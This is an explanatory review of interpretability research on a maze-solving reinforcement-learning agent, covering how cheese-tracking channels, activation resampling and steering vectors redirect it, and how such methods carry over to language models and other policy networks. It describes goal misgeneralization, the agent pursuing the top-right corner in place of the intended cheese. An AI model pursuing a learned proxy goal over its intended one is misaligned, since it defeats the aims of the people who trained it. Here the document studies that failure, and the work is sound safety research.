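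A more complex set of values might still explain the agent's choices. Grietzer proposed one in which the agent gets some value on every turn for being near the top right, gets a fixed bonus for the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. Cheese near the corner is then more attractive because the agent can fetch it without going far from the top right. Grietzer doubted that such a model would predict the agent's choices in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test.

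On a more deflationary reading, training shaped a single policy, a function from images to moves, that sends the mouse to the cheese in some kinds of places and up and to the right in others. Calling these two tendencies "goals" would then add nothing to the description. Fabien Roger made a similar objection to a shard-theory account of how human-like values could form. In that account, a collection of shards serves as V, the part of a system that estimates value. Roger doubted that this predicts anything different from "V is a neural network".

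The regression can't distinguish between these readings. Both allow the probability of getting the cheese to depend on any mixture of distances, so any coefficients would fit either one. It also can't show whether the mouse has the same priorities throughout a maze, because each run contributes only one fork and one outcome. An agent with stable priorities that sets out for the cheese shouldn't change its mind halfway there. To look for such reversals, Grietzer recommends plotting the network's preferred direction at every square of a maze. Another kind of evidence would be parts of the network that can be edited to change only how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse. This is one reason the team went on to look for channels that carry the cheese's position.

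Shard theory also risks explaining too much. The blog post concedes that the mouse's goals are "richer than" the cheese and the top right. The team had expected those two goals, and for a while they dismissed mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. If researchers can explain every exception by adding a new shard, no result could count against the theory. The theory is more useful when it is used to predict, from the history of rewards, which situations will trigger which behavior. One such prediction clearly succeeded, that the mouse would be drawn to cheese near the corner.

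The regression concerns which destination the mouse chooses at the fork, and doesn't directly show how it finds its way there. A network could choose its destination by crude cues and then search for a route, or do both by habit. A reader of Grietzer's post thought the crude cues showed only that the agent was weak, and predicted that better agents would behave more and more like pure cheese-finders. They offered even odds that DreamerV3, a learning method that trains a model of its environment, would produce an agent that gets the cheese more than 90% of the time in the test mazes.

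A team member replied that the network got the cheese in nearly every training episode, as did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. They also thought that this kind of network was basically incapable of learning an explicit pathfinding algorithm such as A*. They would have been somewhat surprised if DreamerV3 had passed 90%, and very surprised if it had passed 99%. The exchange didn't lead to an experiment, but the networks' success in training makes a lack of capacity for the training task a poor explanation for the mouse's behavior.

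### Later tests in similar agents

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) tested the same network in mazes with no walls. The mouse headed for the top-right corner only when it was near the edges and corners of the maze. In the middle, its moves showed no clear direction. A network that simply had a goal of reaching the top-right corner should head there from every square. Adding cheese in the corners or near the center changed the mouse's behavior a lot close to the cheese and hardly at all far away.

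The experimenter then tested whether the network loses information about distant cheese. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's activations, could detect whether the maze contained cheese using almost any layer. Its accuracy was perfect in most layers and still about 90% at the final one, wherever the mouse was. The experimenter had expected the information to vanish from the later layers when the cheese was far away. The network apparently retains information about distant cheese but makes little use of it. In the later layers, the cheese affected the activations much more when it was next to the mouse, and this effect had mostly faded once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

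A cheese shard that activates only when cheese is nearby would produce this behavior, but so would a location-dependent habit. The results fit less well with a top-right shard that works everywhere, because the mouse seems to need walls or edges before it shows a preference for the corner. However, mazes without walls are very unlike the training mazes, which the experimenter lists among the study's limitations. These mazes also can't help resolve the dispute about straight-line distance, because without walls the number of steps and the straight-line distance are almost the same.

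*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, which summarizes a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent with more targets. In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, each of which opens a lock, and then takes a gem. The order is always the same in training. In a test maze with no locks, where the agent could have gone straight to the gem, it still went to the blue key first about 93% of the time. The mouse similarly kept its preference for the top right when the cheese was no longer always there.

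The Heist agent is a poor fit for one part of Turner's version of shard theory, which holds that goals are made of smaller circuits that researchers can manipulate separately. The agent's next target depended on which keys it had already collected, as if different contexts activated different goals, but the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem. These channels responded in nearly the same pattern over time, and their activations differed mainly in strength. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer made the agent go for the green key first in 94% of runs. The thesis used a smaller network than the maze agent's, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, and took most of its results from a single point in training, so its results may be weak evidence about how the mouse's network distinguishes the cheese from the corner.

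## How can changing one activation send the agent somewhere else?

Changing one activation can redirect the mouse because the network computes a rough map of where the cheese is. About halfway through the network, channel 55 is a grid of numbers that are positive around the cheese and slightly negative everywhere else. If someone writes a large positive number elsewhere in the grid, the later layers often respond as though the cheese were there, and the mouse heads for that spot.

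### Finding the channels

Mini and colleagues found channel 55 while checking which activations changed when they removed the cheese from a maze. Mini had built an editor for moving the cheese and walls by hand, and Turner had built a display that redrew the activations as the maze changed. Grietzer went through the affected channels one at a time. When the cheese moved left, the patch of positive activations in channel 55 moved left too.

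A patch that follows the cheese might not affect the mouse, since the later layers might not use it. To test this, Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero and compared the mouse's preferred directions before and after, in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less attracted to the cheese, and nothing else about its behavior seemed to change. The small effect suggests that the later layers also get the cheese's position from somewhere else.

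Turner and Grietzer then looked through all 128 channels at that layer by eye and found eleven that follow the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They could easily have missed a channel that encodes the cheese's position less visibly, for instance as small differences spread over the whole grid.

The eleven channels don't all affect the mouse in the same way. Raising an activation in channel 88 has much the same effect as raising one in channel 55, but in channel 42 the effect seems limited to certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The team also estimated how much each channel contributes to the network's outputs, and concluded that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently.

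### Making the edit

To send the mouse to a particular square, a researcher first scales the square's position from the 25×25 game grid to the channel's 16×16 grid. A square 80% of the way across the maze image and 20% of the way up corresponds to the 13th column of activations and the fourth row from the bottom. The network processes the image as usual up to the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, where the researcher replaces the chosen activation in channel 55 with +5.5. The remaining layers then compute the action probabilities from the altered activations. The network processes each image independently, so the researcher has to repeat the replacement at every step.

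Each activation covers one and a half maze squares, which limits how precisely an edit can target a location. Parallel corridors on either side of a wall are only two squares apart, so a slightly misplaced edit can indicate the wrong corridor, and the route between the two may be very long. Small mazes have the same limit because they are padded, so a 13×13 maze takes up only about 8×8 of the channel's 256 activations.

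Real cheese normally produces a value of about 0.6 in channel 55, so +5.5 is about nine times the natural value. The team tried a range of values on a single maze and picked +5.5 by hand because such a high value worked better.

In that maze, the edit worked reliably for targets in the top half and less well for targets in the bottom half. When it worked, the mouse went to the target even if there was real cheese elsewhere. Otherwise, the mouse typically went towards the top right, as it would have done without the edit. Mini and colleagues also applied edits that had worked in one maze to other mazes of the same size, and in some of those the mouse's most probable path did not change.

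The slightly negative numbers in the rest of the channel, usually around −0.2, seem to matter much less than the positive patch. The next residual block first sets all negative numbers to zero, so these values can't affect the correction that the block computes, but they can still reach later layers through the connection that bypasses the correction. To test whether they matter, the team set the whole channel to −0.2 except at the target, where they put +5.6. The mouse was about as easy to redirect as before, and it was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement had erased the real cheese's positive patch.

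Not every agent uses positive activations this way. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent that collects keys and a gem. In that agent, strongly negative activations mark the regions of interest, and they become much more positive as the agent collects the objects.

An activation nine times its natural value might push the later layers towards certain moves without putting the network in the state it would be in if there were cheese at the target. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found something similar in two language models. They gave each model examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Adding a vector built from correctly matched examples made the models much more likely to give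 the right answer. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference between the activations on correct and shuffled examples. Scaled down to the natural size, they had less than 2% of the effect of copying the natural activations into every layer from that point on.

More tellingly, copying the natural activations into just that layer also had almost no effect. So a successful edit doesn't show that the network normally uses the state the edit seems to imitate. For the maze network, evidence of that has to come from activations that real cheese produced.

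### Copying activations from another maze

Resampling means replacing some of a network's activations with those it computes on a different input. In the maze experiments, that input is a second maze, called the donor. If the eleven channels affect the mouse only through the cheese's position, then replacing their activations with those from a donor with different walls should leave the mouse's behavior unchanged, provided the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the donor's cheese is elsewhere, the mouse should behave as though its own cheese had moved there.

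To test this, the researchers ran the network on the donor maze and saved the activations of the eleven channels. They then ran it on the original maze for each possible mouse position, overwriting those channels with the saved values. The other 117 channels kept their own values, so the later layers still received information about the original walls and perhaps the original cheese.

In one test on 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that the mouse's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

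Moving the cheese often shouldn't change the action at this square, so the 40% is not the share of mazes in which resampling worked. The mouse may have been going to the top right anyway, or the new position may lie down the same corridor as the old one. In the paper's examples, activations from a donor maze with cheese near the top right drew the mouse there. When the donor's cheese was in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead, as it often does when real cheese is far from the top-right corner.

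The 11% is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, which predicts 0%. Mini and colleagues concluded that the channels also weakly influence the mouse through something other than the cheese's position.

For every open square in 30 mazes, the team also calculated how much probability resampling moved from some actions to others, then averaged the results. They did the same with eleven randomly chosen channels from the remaining 117. They also compared channel 55 with one random channel, number 52.

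| Channels replaced | Donor's cheese in the same place | Donor's cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 only | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 only | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Turner thought these results were a bit weaker than they should have been if the hypothesis were true. If the cheese-tracking channels depended only on the cheese's position, the 0.88% would be close to zero. But it is higher than the 0.60% for random channels, about which the team had claimed nothing. It is also about 70% of the 1.26%, so most of the disturbance remains even when the donor's cheese is in the right place.

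One possible explanation is that the team picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's actions. Replacing their values with slightly different ones would then have a larger effect than doing the same to random channels. Channel 52 had much less influence than channel 55 in both conditions, which fits this explanation, although one random channel is weak evidence. Comparing the two conditions for the same channels is more useful. A donor with cheese elsewhere raised the change by 43% for the cheese-tracking channels and slightly lowered it for the random ones.

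The average is also a poor measure of where the mouse ends up. A 13×13 maze has 97 open squares, and in most of them the mouse only has to keep following a corridor. If resampling completely reversed the mouse's choice at one fork and changed nothing else, the average change would be about 1%, yet the mouse would end up in a different part of the maze. In one of the team's examples, the mouse was undecided between the cheese and the top right, and an average change of 1.3% was enough to make it ignore the cheese.

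A reader of the blog post suggested giving more weight to squares where the mouse would spend more time, as estimated from the action probabilities. A change at a fork on the mouse's usual route would then count for more than a change in a dead end it never enters. The test at the decision square partly does this, because it covers only the fork that matters most. However, a tiny shift in probability can change which action is likeliest there, and so change the test's result. Still, a gap of 40% to 11% over 200 mazes is fairly strong evidence that the channels matter mainly because of the cheese's position.

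The resampling results also partly resolve the doubt about oversized edits. The network produces the donor's activations on a real maze, and copying them into eleven channels at one layer often changes the mouse's decision. The later layers must therefore use these channels at their natural values. In the language models that Shih and colleagues tested, by contrast, copying natural activations into one layer had almost no effect. The +5.5 edit could still have effects that real cheese doesn't.

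An edit at one layer can fail completely in other agents that navigate grids. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through grids written as text. The researchers made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent, so that no action was optimal in both. Then they copied the activations from one grid's run into the other's. Copying them at all layers changed the model's action every time. Copying them at a single layer never changed it in 456 attempts, even when the researchers replaced the activations for the whole grid, and even though they could decode the goal's approximate position from the model's activations.

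They took this to mean that the information behind the model's choice of action is spread across layers. The maze network's design probably makes it easier to redirect, because everything the later layers receive about the image has to pass through the layer that Mini and colleagues edited. A language model can copy information from one part of its text to another at many layers, so a copy made before the edited layer may survive the edit.

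### Scoring every square

Choosing good examples can make any edit look effective, so Mini and colleagues needed a measure that they could compute for every possible target. They used the *normalized path probability*. For a square that is n steps from the start by the shortest path, the score is

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ is the probability that the network gives to the correct first move, p₂ is the probability it gives to the correct second move, and so on. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. For the starting square, the score is the probability of doing nothing.

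The nth root makes near and far squares comparable. If every correct move has a probability of 0.9, the chance of making them all is about 35% over 10 steps and about 0.5% over 50 steps. The normalized score is 0.9 in both cases.

It is easy to mistake the score for a success rate. Suppose a path has ten steps. The mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.95 at nine of them, but at one fork the probability is only 0.1. The chance of completing the whole path without an error is

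0.95⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.063

and the score is the tenth root of this, about 0.76. A square with a score of 0.76 may therefore be one that the mouse reaches directly only about 6% of the time. The high probabilities in the corridors largely hide the fork where the mouse usually goes wrong.

Even the 6% leaves out runs in which the mouse pauses or takes a wrong turn and comes back, so it isn't quite a success rate. For example, if the mouse stays still at the fork with probability 0.8 and enters each of two corridors with probability 0.1, it will eventually enter the correct corridor about half the time. The score also includes credit for squares the mouse only passes through on its way somewhere else.

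The researchers took 100 mazes and removed the cheese so that it would not compete with the edit. In each maze, they aimed the edit at every open square in turn, calculated that square's score, and drew the scores as a heatmap. They made the same kind of heatmap for each maze with the unedited network, where squares close to the top-right path already score highly because the mouse tends to follow that path.

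They compared three versions of the edit:

- one activation in channel 55, set to +5.5
- one activation in each of seven channels that they considered effective (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113), set to +2.3
- one activation in each of the eleven cheese-tracking channels, set to +1.0

On 13×13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 for the channel 55 edit and 0.695 for the eleven-channel edit. This small difference can compound over a whole path. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 corresponds to a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly, and a score of 0.695 to a 2.6% chance. These percentages are illustrations, not measured success rates, because each average combines squares that are easy to reach with squares that are nearly impossible to reach. The averages also don't show how much the edit itself contributes, since some of those squares score well without it.

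The eleven-channel edit also did better than the channel 55 edit at the other maze sizes, with the seven-channel edit in between. If the original activations are near zero, the eleven-channel edit moves the layer's activations by a total distance of about √11 ≈ 3.3, compared with 5.5 for the channel 55 edit, so a larger change can't explain its advantage. Spreading a weaker signal over more of the channels that normally carry the cheese's position seems to work better than putting a very strong one into a single channel.

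### Where retargeting fails

Retargeting works best for squares close to the top-right path. Mini and colleagues averaged the scores for the seven-channel edit by how many steps each target was from the nearest point on this path. The average was about 0.9 for targets on the path, below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away, and around 0.2 for targets up to 50 steps away.

If a target off the path has a score of 0.3 and the direct route to it takes 25 moves, the mouse will almost never reach it by that route, because the chance of making 25 moves with a probability of 0.3 each is less than one in a trillion. An average score of 0.3 may also come from a few targets that the mouse reaches easily and many that it hardly ever reaches, so the average alone doesn't show whether most targets score near 0.3.

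The unedited network also gives lower scores to squares far from the top-right path, so the edit doesn't explain all of the decline. To account for this, the researchers divided the score with the edit by the score without it. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so on average the edit made even remote squares more likely destinations. But if the original probability was very small, the mouse may still have almost no chance of getting there, even after a large relative increase.

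Average scores also fell as mazes got larger, with all three versions of the edit. Much of the decline is probably because large mazes have more squares far from the top-right path. Their longer paths don't lower the score by themselves, because the nth root corrects for length. One of the larger mazes in the team's earlier blog post seemed to allow more retargeting than others, but the later measurements over 100 mazes didn't show this to be a general pattern.

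Before the team made these measurements, a reader asked how often they could send the mouse to the top left or the bottom right of the largest mazes. One of the blog post's authors gave an "off-the-cuff" estimate of 50% for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, using edits to about eleven activations, and added, "Haven't run the stats". These are guesses based on experience with the network, but they do estimate how often the mouse would arrive, which the path scores don't measure.

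### Why real cheese works better

The researchers also made a set of maps without editing the network, by placing real cheese on each square in turn. This gave higher scores than any of the edits. If the eleven channels carried all the information about the cheese through this layer, a good enough edit to them should work as well as moving the cheese. Mini and colleagues therefore concluded that the network probably has other cheese-seeking circuits they hadn't found.

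This seems likely, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the edit is a crude imitation of cheese. Cheese in the middle of the image can affect up to 100 of the 256 activations in each channel at this layer, whereas the edit sets only one activation in each of the eleven channels the team already knew about, all to the same value. Some of the gap may come from details that the edit leaves out of those eleven channels.

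Resampling the eleven channels from the same maze with the cheese at the target could separate the two explanations, because the channels would get exactly the values that real cheese produces there. If the mouse still reached the target less often than with real cheese, the missing information would have to be in the other 117 channels. Setting channel 55 to zero has only a small effect, which shows that the network doesn't depend on any one channel for the cheese's position. But it doesn't show whether the spare information is in the other ten cheese-tracking channels or outside them.

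Even real cheese often fails to draw the mouse to the bottom-right corner. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a follow-up study of the same network, the experimenter put cheese exactly in that corner of 1,000 mazes of size 15×15, and the unedited mouse reached it in about 40% of them. The experimenter chose this size because the success rate in 25×25 mazes was extremely low. The guess of 14% for sending the mouse to the bottom right was for the largest mazes, so it may not be much worse than what real cheese achieves there.

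An edit may fail because it doesn't reach the whole network, but real cheese is visible in the image and can reach every circuit that detects cheese. The mouse also has trouble getting to real cheese in the bottom right, so the edit's limited reach can't explain all of its trouble there. These failures don't show whether the network contains a general search. It may use a heuristic that works mainly for targets near the top right, or a search that works for targets anywhere but is often aimed at the top-right corner instead of the cheese.

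## What do the cheese vector and the top-right vector do?

Subtracting the cheese vector from the network's activations makes the mouse mostly ignore the cheese, and adding the top-right vector draws it to the top-right corner. Both are steering vectors, meaning each is the difference between one layer's activations on two images. A researcher adds this difference to the activations on later images or subtracts it from them. Unlike an edit to channel 55, which requires knowing what that channel tracks, a steering vector requires only two images that differ in the right way.

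### The cheese vector

To make the cheese vector, Mini and colleagues ran the network on two images of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, with the mouse at the start in both. They used the layer that contains the cheese-tracking channels, so the vector has 32,768 numbers:

v = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese)

At each step, the edit replaces the current activations A with A + αv, where v is the cheese vector or the top-right vector. The coefficient α sets the edit's direction and strength, so α = −1 subtracts v.

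Suppose the layer had only two activations, equal to (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector would be (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the mouse later reached the top-right corner and the activations there were (0, 0), subtracting the vector would change them to (−1, −1). The remaining layers would then compute the action probabilities from those numbers.

At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector v has the same effect as deleting the cheese, because subtracting v from A(with cheese) leaves A(without cheese). But the team computed v once and reused it at every square. After the mouse moves, the activations differ from those used to compute v, so subtracting it may leave activations that the network would not compute for a maze without cheese.

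The two can differ only if the mouse is, or started, fairly close to the cheese. Each activation at this layer depends on only part of the image. If the mouse's starting and current positions are both far enough from the cheese, no activation depends on both the mouse and the cheese. The cheese then makes the same contribution in both positions, and the subtraction removes it exactly. Judging by how far the cheese's influence spreads at this layer, the mouse has to be roughly 16 squares away, which is possible only in the larger mazes.

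Mini and colleagues tested subtracting the cheese vector at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The median probability of the move towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of the move towards the top right rose substantially, and the other actions barely changed. The probability of going to the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. The subtraction works much more reliably than retargeting, but its effect is also easier to achieve, since a mouse that ignores the cheese only has to follow its default behavior.

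To test whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect, the team added random numbers of similar magnitude to the same activations. This made the mouse's moves somewhat incoherent, whereas subtracting the cheese vector left it navigating competently to the top right.

Vectors taken from other mazes are a better control, because they are real cheese vectors. The vector from maze 0 (the team numbers mazes by the random seed that generates them) had no effect in maze 3 but worked in maze 795, which has different walls and its cheese in the same place as maze 0. The team found that a vector generally works in another maze if the cheese there is within about two squares of its position in the original maze. This tolerance isn't surprising, since each activation covers about one and a half squares.

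The team first guessed that the vector carried a general motivation to get cheese. Such a vector should work wherever the cheese is, so the failed transfers are evidence against this guess. Grietzer suggested instead that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location from the network.

If the cheese vector hides the cheese from the network, the mouse should behave as it does in the same maze without cheese. Its behavior was practically identical in mazes 0 and 12, but visibly different in maze 7. Mini and colleagues concluded that hiding the cheese is a good approximation to what the vector does but "not the whole story". They showed examples rather than counting matches, so it's hard to say how common the exceptions are. The way the vector is calculated guarantees agreement at the starting square, so only the other squares test the idea.

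### The top-right vector

A member of the team told Turner that one successful vector could be a fluke. Turner had already tried and failed to find others, but he gave himself a day to find a second one. *Maze-solving agents* (2023) reports that his first idea worked, though he had given it a 30% chance.

The idea came from an observation of Grietzer's. In many mazes the mouse can't reach the extreme top-right corner of the grid, and it is more strongly drawn to the top right when the last reachable square is closer to that corner. Turner therefore took a maze and opened a corridor to the corner, leaving the mouse at the start and the cheese where it was. He then subtracted the activations for the original maze:

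w = A(path to the corner) − A(original maze)

The later paper's formula has the two mazes in the opposite order, but the paper's illustration and the blog post use the order given here.

According to Turner, the mouse has to be able to reach the corner, and an isolated empty square there doesn't work. The network may be responding to how that part of the image looks rather than checking whether a route exists, since a corridor there looks different from an isolated square. Activations at this layer also don't depend on enough of the image to follow a long route across a large maze.

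In maze 0, the unedited mouse ends up in a dead end below the corner, but adding the vector makes it go to the corner. Across 100 mazes, adding the vector strongly increased the probability of the move towards the top right at the decision square. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and it had none in one 3×3 maze, though Turner didn't know why.

Turner also varied the coefficient in maze 0:

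| Coefficient | Effect of adding the top-right vector |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | Little further change, though the mouse now goes up the rightmost column instead of down |
| 10 | Little further change |
| 20 | The mouse becomes much more likely to move down or left at every square |

Turner describes the top-right vector's pull toward the corner as adjustable, with a coefficient of 0.5 attracting the mouse a little more and 1 or 2 a lot more. This holds over a narrow range at best. Beyond that range, the effect levels off, and eventually the vector pushes the mouse away from the corner. The paper reports that tuning the coefficients of both the cheese vector and the top-right vector made no appreciable difference.

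The top-right vector transfers between mazes more easily than the cheese vector does. Adding the top-right vector from maze 0 took the mouse to the corner in maze 2. In maze 28, the mouse went up and then right but didn't quite reach the corner. In the oddest case, Turner added a vector from a very small maze in a much larger one, and the mouse navigated competently to the middle.

One explanation is that the vector marks a place in the image rather than the maze's top-right corner. If the padding surrounds a small maze on all sides, that corner is near the middle of the image, and the mouse went to about the same place in the larger maze. If so, the top-right vector works much like an edit to channel 55. It provides a location to the later layers, which direct the mouse there through corridors that were not in either of the mazes used to make the vector.

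In the team's example of combining the two vectors, subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go all the way to the corner. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the edits didn't interfere with each other. But the edits have much the same effect, because a mouse that ignores the cheese already tends to go to the top right. Two vectors with opposite effects would be a harder test. A reader of the post proposed a precise test for interference, which is to check whether the change from both edits together equals the sum of the changes from each alone, for many pairs of coefficients, but gave no results.

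### Other maze networks

Turner had avoided looking at results from Langosco and colleagues' other 14 maze networks, each trained with a different cheese region. He predicted, with 80% confidence, that subtracting the cheese vector would visibly work in at least seven of them.

Subtracting the cheese vector worked in essentially every network that ever goes out of its way for cheese. The network trained with cheese only in the corner square never does, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. The 2×2 network rarely does, which makes its result ambiguous. In the 14×14 network, the edited mouse weakly avoided the cheese instead of ignoring it, and Turner suggested that a smaller coefficient might work better there.

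Turner judged these results by eye, from plots of the mouse's preferred directions in a few mazes. All the networks share one design and one training method, so the replication shows that the cheese vector isn't specific to one training run, but it is little evidence about other kinds of agent.

### Why does each vector work in only one direction?

Adding the cheese vector to the network's activations has almost no effect when the maze contains cheese. Subtracting the top-right vector also has almost no effect, and Turner wrote that he didn't know why.

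Grietzer's idea could explain the cheese vector. If subtracting it amounts to hiding the cheese, adding it amounts to showing the mouse cheese it can already see. A reader of *Maze-solving agents* explained the top-right vector in the same way, suggesting that adding it creates the illusion of a path to the corner, while subtracting it would mean removing a path that wasn't there.

The formulas partly support this. In a maze without cheese, adding the cheese vector at the starting square gives exactly the activations for the maze with cheese. In a maze that already has a path to the corner, subtracting the top-right vector gives exactly the activations for the maze without the path. So each vector can work even in the "wrong" direction, given a suitable maze. Successful edits bring the activations closer to those for a real maze, whereas unsuccessful ones push them towards activations that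 may not match any maze, such as when the same piece of cheese is added twice.

That still doesn't explain why a doubled signal has no effect. The edit to channel 55 worked better at about nine times the natural value, so the later layers do respond to exaggerated signals. But when the team edited all eleven cheese-tracking channels, it chose a value of just +1.0, so the high value in channel 55 may only have made up for the missing signal in the others.

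The mouse fails to get the cheese in almost three in ten of the mazes where it has to choose, so its interest in cheese isn't already at its maximum either. Grietzer's idea is consistent with these failures if the mouse sees the cheese but goes elsewhere for other reasons. A stronger signal about the cheese's position might not help in those mazes.

The 6×6 network is harder to explain this way, because adding the cheese vector in maze 0 increased its cheese-seeking even though the cheese was just as visible as it was to the 5×5 network. This is only one maze, but it suggests that the asymmetry depends on details of the particular network rather than following from the cheese being visible.

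Another reader objected that, at this layer, the top-right vector seems to carry something closer to "there is a path here" than an overall attraction to the top right. If the network used the path to compute that attraction and the vector carried it, subtracting the vector should weaken the attraction whether or not there is a path, but nothing happens. The reader proposed trying a later layer, where the attraction itself might be represented. A member of the team replied that, as far as they remembered, the cheese vector had given good results only at the layer they were using.

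A third suggestion concerns the function after this layer, which sets negative numbers to zero. If the activations that signal a path are near zero when there is no path, subtracting from them makes them negative, and the function sets them back to zero. This could explain much of the top-right result, although negative numbers can also bypass the function. It can't explain the cheese vector result in the same way, because the function leaves positive numbers unchanged, however large they are. The two asymmetries may therefore have different causes.

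A reader also proposed raising the coefficient gradually from negative to positive and measuring how each of the next few layers responds. A flat response on one side of zero would show where the edit loses its effect. Nobody in the discussion reported doing this experiment.

### From mazes to language models

The maze results encouraged Turner to expect much more from the method. Mini and colleagues proposed the "algebraic value-editing conjecture" that equally simple arithmetic can deeply change safety-relevant properties of a model without retraining. Their example is a "niceness vector", the difference between a language model's activations on prompts that lead to nice completions and on prompts that lead to not-nice ones. A researcher would add this vector to the model's activations when it processes other text.

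Turner recorded how likely he thought it was that such edits could quickly change a language model's values. In January 2023, when the cheese vector had worked in only a few mazes, he said 60%. In early March he lowered this to 35%, because other vectors had failed in the maze network, and then raised it to 65% after the top-right vector and related work by others. In May 2023, Turner and others published results on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model. A version for Meta's Llama 2, called contrastive activation addition, followed in January 2024. It averages the difference in activations over sets of contrasting examples instead of using one pair.

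The maze work clearly influenced later work, but it was not the first to involve steering vectors in language models. Mini and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues that extracted such vectors, and an earlier "truth vector" in language models gave Turner the idea for the cheese vector. Two claims about the maze work therefore go too far. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* credits it with leading to the discovery that steering works in language models, and Turner later wrote that he had made his prediction "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors".

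Braun (2026) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors are effective on average, but that the size of their effect varies between inputs and they are unreliable for many behaviors.

### Steering vectors in later policy networks

In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) brought the language-model methods back to a small navigation task, but the methods failed. The researchers trained a small network to cross a grid with two routes to the goal, one at the top and one at the bottom, using a reward that favored neither. They then tried to make the network prefer one route by editing its activations.

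They tested three existing methods, all of which learn from activations recorded on successful runs along each route. Contrastive activation addition subtracts the average activations for one route from the average for the other. K-Steer trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets of activations and pushes new activations towards the desired class. COAST builds a matrix from the two sets and multiplies the activations by it. The table gives the average probability of taking the desired route, over five repetitions.

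| Method | Steering to the top route | Steering to the bottom route |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random direction | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 |

None of the three did clearly better than a random direction. The reason is easy to see at the fork. The network has no memory, so its activations there are the same whichever route it is about to take, and the difference between them is

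h(top) − h(bottom) = h − h = 0

The activations differ only after the agent has moved, so a vector built from them represents where each route leads. Adding it at the fork won't necessarily make the agent more likely to choose either route.

Policy gradient steering, the researchers' own method, avoids this problem by using actions. For each action in the recorded runs, it calculates how the activations would have to change to make that action more probable. It then averages these changes, weighting each by how far the run's score was above or below average. Runs that take the desired route score higher. The result is still a fixed vector that anyone can add or remove, but computing it is close to doing a step of training. The researchers edited two layers with this method and only one with the others. The extra layer doesn't explain the gap, because the method still reached 0.81 for the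 top route when they edited only the layer used for the others.

The result is consistent with the success of the cheese vector. That vector comes from two images, one with cheese and one without, so the activations differ before the mouse makes any choice. In the gridworld, the researchers compared routes instead, and the observation at the fork is the same for both. The maze method is limited because it needs a visible cue that someone can add or remove. There may be no such pair of images for "prefer the upper route".

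A fixed vector also works poorly when the right edit changes from moment to moment. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) steered a network that flies eight small drones to their goals. They took their fixed direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active features, rather than from a pair of inputs. The fixed direction reduced the drones' average error in following a changing target velocity only from 0.322 to 0.305 metres per second, and it increased their error in flying a square formation from 0.280 to 0.466.

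Das and colleagues also trained a small separate network to choose a new edit at every step, which cut the two errors to 0.085 and 0.086. Besides being more flexible than a constant vector, that network had the advantage of receiving the target velocity or the other drones' positions as input, which a constant vector can't carry. In a maze, the cheese stays in the same place throughout an episode, so a single vector computed before the mouse moves can keep working until the end.

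## Do these edits change what the agent wants or where it takes the cheese to be?

Editing channel 55 probably changes where the network represents the cheese to be without changing the mouse's attraction to cheese. Tests in a maze with only one object can't prove this, because a mouse with a new goal would take the same route as a mouse with a false belief about where the cheese is. Agents that choose between several objects allow a better test, and researchers have since run versions of it on a game agent and a robot arm.

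Mini and colleagues at first described their edits as changes to the mouse's goals. In the summary of their blog post, they wrote that they had modified "the net's runtime goals" and found what they thought was a "motivational API", a place in the network where a programmer can set what the mouse pursues.

### The objection

A commenter on the post asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change an agent's belief about where the cheese is, but not its desire for cheese, and channel 55 changes when the cheese moves. On this view, writing a large positive number into the top left of the channel makes the network treat the top left as the cheese's location, without changing how much the mouse wants cheese.

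The objection can be made without crediting a small image-processing network with beliefs and desires, which would be a stretch. A state is belief-like if it changes as the agent's surroundings change, and goal-like if it stays the same through those changes and determines which of the things around it the agent heads for. Channel 55 is belief-like by this standard.

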